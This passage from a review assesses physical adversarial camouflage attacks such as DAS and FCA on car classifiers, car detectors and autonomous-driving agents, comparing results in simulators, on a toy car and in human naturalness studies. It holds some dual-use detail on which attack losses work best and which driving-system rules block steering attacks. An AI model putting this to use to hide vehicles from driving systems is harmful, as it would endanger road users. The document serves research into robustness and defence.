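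That harmless picture alone lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 25.64 points, to 47.87%. This is more than three-fifths of the 41.02-point drop from the full attack. The attention loss accounts for the other 15.38 points.

On VGG-19 and DenseNet, the picture instead raised accuracy. The plain smiling face in the 2024 article did the same, lifting VGG-19's accuracy from 40.62% to 58.00%, perhaps because a decorated car looks more like a race car. Comparing the attack with an unpainted car therefore understates its effect on these two networks. The attack leaves VGG-19's accuracy only 10 points lower than with an unpainted car, but 28 points lower than with the smiling face.

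Compared with the plain face, the attack lowers accuracy by 20 to 28 points on all four classifiers, a much more even result than the drops from the unpainted car, which range from 10 to 41 points. ResNet-152's accuracy with the plain face was 55.02% in the 2024 article, 7 points higher than in the ablation, possibly because the smoothing term altered the face there. The attack's own effect on ResNet-152 is therefore uncertain, roughly between 15 and 23 points.

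The 2024 article also tests whether scattering attention is the best way to use the map. It adds a loss that draws attention for a wrong class, the label a classifier gives the seed picture, onto the painted area. On average across six classifiers, the original attention loss lowered accuracy by 22.68 points, the new one by 25.71, and the two together by 27.15. Wang and colleagues conclude that attracting attention is easier than distracting it. This fits the earlier results on image files, where Chen and colleagues also did best when they set the correct class against a rival class.

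### Detectors in the simulator

DAS had a smaller effect on the two detectors than on ResNet-152. On Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them, P@0.5 fell from 86.04% to 62.11%. On YOLOv5, which predicts boxes and labels in a single pass, it fell from 92.07% to 72.58%. MeshAdv lowered YOLOv5's score slightly further, to 72.45%, a difference of about four images in the test set. Wang and colleagues' claim that DAS outperforms the best existing methods is therefore not true for every model they tested.

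Even with the camouflage, both detectors still found the car correctly in most of the images. The drops are measured against the unpainted car, so they include any effect a harmless smiling face would have had. The classifier results show that this effect can be large and go in either direction.

### Whether the camouflage looks natural

Wang and colleagues asked 106 people about the appearance of the camouflaged cars, a test the PS-GAN paper lacked. DAS scored 60.4% for naturalness (64 people), and the next best method scored 43.4% (46 people).

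This clear lead over the other attacks supports the decision to start from a meaningful picture and protect its edges. It gives weaker support to the claim about human attention, because about four in ten people did not find the DAS car natural, and naturalness ratings do not measure whether someone would notice the car in traffic or suspect that the paint had a purpose.

### The toy car

For the physical test, the researchers stuck printed camouflage on a toy car and took 144 photographs. Faster R-CNN's correct detections fell from 98 photographs (68.06%) without the camouflage to 64 (44.44%) with it, and YOLOv5's fell from all 144 to 133 (92.36%).

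Faster R-CNN's score fell by almost 24 points, nearly the same as in the simulator. YOLOv5's fell by less than 8 points, compared with more than 19 in the simulator. So the printed pattern made YOLOv5, the more accurate of the two detectors, miss the toy in only 11 photographs.

The classifiers recognised the toy car only 40% to 58% of the time without any camouflage. Their results are weak evidence about real cars, since a model that fails on about half of the photographs of the uncamouflaged toy may be responding to its size, material or surroundings as much as to its paint.

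A toy car also avoids many difficulties of a full-sized vehicle. A real car has large curved panels, reflective paint and windows that the pattern cannot cover, and on the road it is usually moving and farther from the camera. Wang and colleagues left tests on real vehicles to future work. In their 2024 article, they again used a toy car, citing limited funds, and again listed a real vehicle as a next step.

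## Later tests: detectors, human viewers and driving systems

Soon after DAS, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, presented the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, which was built for detectors. The researchers, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Military Science, tested it on the simulated images that the Beihang group had used for DAS. They objected that DAS paints only the roof, bonnet and doors, so little of the pattern is visible from some angles. They also argued that an attack on attention suits classifiers better than detectors.

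### The FCA retest

FCA covers the whole body of the car except the glass, tyres and lights. It starts from random noise instead of a seed picture and trains the texture against the detector YOLOv3. For each predicted box, YOLOv3 outputs a score for whether the box contains any object and a probability for each class. The FCA loss is a weighted sum of the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the object score and the probability of "car", so lowering it worsens every part of the detector's output. Another term smooths the texture.

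The FCA researchers also repeated the toy-car test, again with 144 photographs. They included CAMOU, an older attack that repeats one pattern over the whole car, and their own version of DAS, extended to cover the whole car. The table shows the results for two of their four detectors. The researchers took the simulator figures for the unpainted car, CAMOU and the original DAS from the DAS paper.

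| P@0.5 (%) | YOLOv5, simulator | Faster R-CNN, simulator | YOLOv5, toy car | Faster R-CNN, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 92.07 | 86.04 | 100 | 88.89 |
| CAMOU | 74.01 | 69.64 | 72.22 | 44.44 |
| DAS | 72.58 | 62.11 | 100 | 65.28 |
| DAS on the whole car | 60.52 | 51.43 | 94.44 | 43.06 |
| FCA | 32.07 | 34.00 | 65.28 | 24.31 |

DAS beats CAMOU on all four detectors in the simulator but loses to it on all four when tested on the toy car. YOLOv5 detects the DAS toy car in every photograph.

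The retest confirms one of the Beihang group's results. With DAS on the toy, Faster R-CNN detected it in 34 fewer photographs, the same drop as in the original test. YOLOv5 missed the toy 11 times in the original test, so DAS has at most a small effect on that detector.

Extending the DAS pattern to the whole car lowered P@0.5 by about 15 points, averaged over the four detectors, both in the simulator and on the toy car. DAS then performed about as well as CAMOU or better on three detectors, but still much worse on YOLOv5.

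FCA scored a further 22 points lower than the extended DAS in the simulator and 20 points lower on the toy. Wang and colleagues credit this gap to their loss function, but the two attacks differ in other ways. FCA doesn't have to keep a smiling face recognisable, a requirement that weakens DAS. FCA also trained on YOLOv3, and its lead is largest on YOLOv5, a later detector from the same family. The gap therefore reflects the combined effect of all the differences between the attacks. Wang and colleagues also had more reason to get the best out of their own attack than out of DAS, a rival.

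FCA scattered ResNet-50's attention in the published examples, even though FCA's loss function doesn't use attention maps. Scattered attention may therefore be partly a side effect of fooling a model, not only a way to fool it.

### Other tests on detectors

A larger simulator test at Beihang, which Liu did not coauthor, found DAS and FCA almost equally effective. In *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors on images from more than 20,000 positions. They measured average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. DAS lowered AP by 7.34 points on average and FCA by 7.71, while an attack called ASA lowered it by 14.51. Like DAS, ASA targets attention, so this approach can be effective against detectors.

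*Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the test, gives the results for each detector. DAS lowered the scores of all three by 6 to 8 points. FCA's effect varied more, with a drop of about 5 points on YOLOv6 and nearly 10 on Faster R-CNN. These drops are much smaller than those in the FCA paper, perhaps because the researchers trained each pattern only briefly.

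The scene also made a large difference. In a roundabout scene at noon, DAS cut Faster R-CNN's AP from 34.7 to 7.85. In a left-turn scene at noon, it raised YOLOv3's AP from 42.15 to 69.58. A single average can hide cases where the camouflage makes a car easier to detect.

In 2025, Li and colleagues, with Liu as corresponding author, reported much larger effects. They trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 on simulator images so that both detectors reached an AP above 99 on the unpainted car. With the camera 20 metres behind the moving car, DAS lowered YOLOv5's AP to 56.2 in one simulated town and 49.5 in another, and YOLOv3's to 65.8 and 54.9.

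Their test included a random-noise texture as a control, which the original detector experiments lacked. AP stayed at 95.6 or higher with the noise, so nearly all of the drop came from the design of the DAS pattern. An ordinary smiling face would have been an even closer control. The camera always followed from behind, which made the attacker's task easier than it was with the 40 angles in the 2023 test and may explain much of the difference between the two results.

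In the same experiment, an adversarial patch stuck on the car beat DAS in three of the four comparisons, lowering AP to 16.5 in the best case. A random patch, used as a control, lowered AP to 24.3 in the same test, so most of the adversarial patch's effect may have come from covering part of the car.

In 2024, three years after FCA, Wang and colleagues published Triplet Attention Suppression, the Beihang group's follow-up to DAS. Its experiments are described as "for classification tasks", so they don't resolve the objection about detectors. The method adds a loss that draws attention towards a wrong class, but it remains an open question whether this would help against detectors.

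### DAS against newer detectors

In May 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology compared DAS with more recent attacks in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They trained DAS, FCA and another attack against YOLOv3 and tested them on a range of detectors. All three kept some effect on YOLOv3 and similar networks but were much weaker against detectors of a different design. This counts against DAS, which was designed to attack attention so that it would transfer between models.

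Older attacks may perform poorly because they were trained with a crude renderer, even if their loss functions are good. To separate the two effects, the Harbin researchers retrained several classic attacks with their own, more realistic renderer. The attacks improved but still performed worse than the new method.

That method combines a loss on the detector's final output with a loss on its internal features. The researchers removed each in turn and measured how often the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. With both losses, the attack succeeded in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the group of detectors. Success dropped to between 41% and 47% without the output loss, and to between 58% and 69% without the feature loss.

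Liu and colleagues class DAS as an attack on internal features that lacks direct guidance from the output. In their experiment they removed parts of their own attack, not of DAS, but the results support the FCA researchers' view that an attack on a detector should target the detector's output. The results also partly support the Beihang group's approach, because disrupting features that models share improved transfer. The Harbin researchers were also promoting a rival method.

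Most attacks of this kind have worked poorly against newer detectors. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, with the same weather, camera positions and lighting for every attack. The attacks included FCA and CAMOU but not DAS. The strongest vehicle attack, ACTIVE, cut some detectors' recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) by more than 70%, while other attacks cut it by less than 20%. Most were less effective against EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO series.

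Lian and colleagues also found that attacks did worse in their benchmark than in the papers that introduced the attacks. They suggest that this is because the newer detectors are more robust and the benchmark covers harder and more varied conditions. Either reason could apply to DAS, whose original tests used detectors from 2021 and earlier. More accurate detectors are not always more robust, though, since some of the benchmark's most accurate models resisted attacks poorly.

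### What people see

Liu's group and researchers at Tsinghua University tested whether DAS and similar attacks look natural and escape people's attention (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*). They recruited 126 people on campus and showed them simulated images of cars while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person viewed 320 of the 2,688 images for 2.5 seconds each, scoring the naturalness of each image from 1 to 5 after viewing it.

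The images covered five attacks, including DAS, CAMOU and MeshAdv. A clean car scored 3.93 for naturalness, and all five attacks scored far lower, with MeshAdv the highest at 2.77. DAS had clearly led the other methods in its own paper's survey, but it did not lead in this larger test. Some of the gap between the attacks and the clean car may arise because most cars are a single colour, so any decoration looks less natural.

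Replacing the smiling face with a cat, the most natural of the ten pictures tried, raised the DAS rating by about 5%. Changing only the viewing conditions improved ratings by up to 35%, and cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. A survey that shows each attack from only one or two angles can therefore produce a misleading ranking.

In the eye-tracking results, people gave lower ratings to images in which their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the car. This supports the idea behind DAS, that a pattern that draws less attention might look more natural. But gaze on the DAS cars did not differ detectably from gaze on cars with the other attacks (average p-value 0.967).

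That comparison was with other attacks, not clean cars, so it doesn't show how much attention the smiling face attracts in absolute terms. The viewers also knew they had to judge naturalness, which gave them a reason to inspect the car. People walking past it in the street might behave differently.

The same researchers surveyed 48 physical attacks from other papers, 20 of which were claimed to be natural or hard to notice. For 11 of those 20, the claim was made without any experiment to support it.

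### From a missed car to a crash

A driving system processes many images a second and can keep track of objects it has already detected. If the detector misses a car in one frame, the tracking software can use the car's last position and speed to estimate where it is now. The system loses track of the car only if the detector keeps missing it.

In the DAS paper's simulator test, YOLOv5 failed on 27% of the images. Consecutive video frames show a car from nearly the same angle, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Ten failures in a row are therefore probably more likely than the two-in-a-million chance that would apply if each failure were independent. Because the 27% figure is based on separate images, it does not show how long a car would stay hidden. PS-GAN's street test, which used still photographs of a sign, has the same limitation.

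Many vehicles also carry sensors that paint is unlikely to fool. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how radar tracks nearby vehicles and LiDAR measures distances with pulses of light. The driving system combines these signals with the camera images before it plans a path. If a car the cameras miss is in another lane, the planned path may not depend on it at all.

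The same researchers tested the camera model of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on recorded video by altering the pixels showing the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres in the model's distance estimate, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. An error that large could be dangerous, but the researchers altered the video frame by frame, which isn't possible with a painted car. Because the video was recorded, the test also couldn't show how the vehicle would have responded.

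### Tests of whole driving systems

Li and colleagues warned that component errors "do not necessarily lead to system level effect", but tested DAS only on the two detectors. In their system-level tests, the danger came from the behaviour of other road users, and they used no camouflage or patches.

The first set used eight kinds of dangerous situation, such as a vehicle running a red light, with four routes for each. The researchers tested three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The three programs collided in an average of 25%, 63% and 75% of cases.

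In the second set, another program controlled nearby vehicles and tried to cause a collision. CARLA's built-in autopilot, which follows fixed rules, had almost no collisions in ordinary traffic, but with the hostile vehicles it collided in 17% of cases in one town and 21% in another. The collision rate of the best of the three trained programs rose from 34% to 81% in the first town and from 11% to 59% in the second. These results show that the driving programs are fragile, but not how much a camouflaged car would affect them.

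*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer because it used printed-style patterns against complete driving agents. The team attacked three agents from a public CARLA competition, TCP, NEAT and Rails. They designed patches for the road surface, with full access to each agent's neural network but not to the rest of its software. Some patches were meant to make the vehicle stop and others to make it leave its lane.

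The stopping patches worked on all three agents. Against TCP, the researchers repeated the test three times with the same result, and a patch of random noise had no effect. A patch they had not adjusted for the simulator's lighting also failed.

At first, the steering patches failed completely, even though they fooled the neural networks. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the vehicle to follow, and a separate controller turns those points into steering. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule makes the vehicle steer towards the target instead. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's network predict points leading left into the opposite lane, but the vehicle stayed on course.

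To confirm the cause, Wong and colleagues switched off the rule in TCP, and the vehicle then left its lane. NEAT still turned correctly without its rule, probably because of its controller. The researchers calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town they used.

The rest of the system did not block a false reason to stop, but the GPS route contradicted a false steering direction. An attack like DAS, which hides a car, would have to cause a third kind of error by making the vehicle keep moving when it should brake. The rule that protected TCP's steering would not help, because a GPS route contains no information about other cars. Radar or LiDAR might help, but none of the three agents used either.
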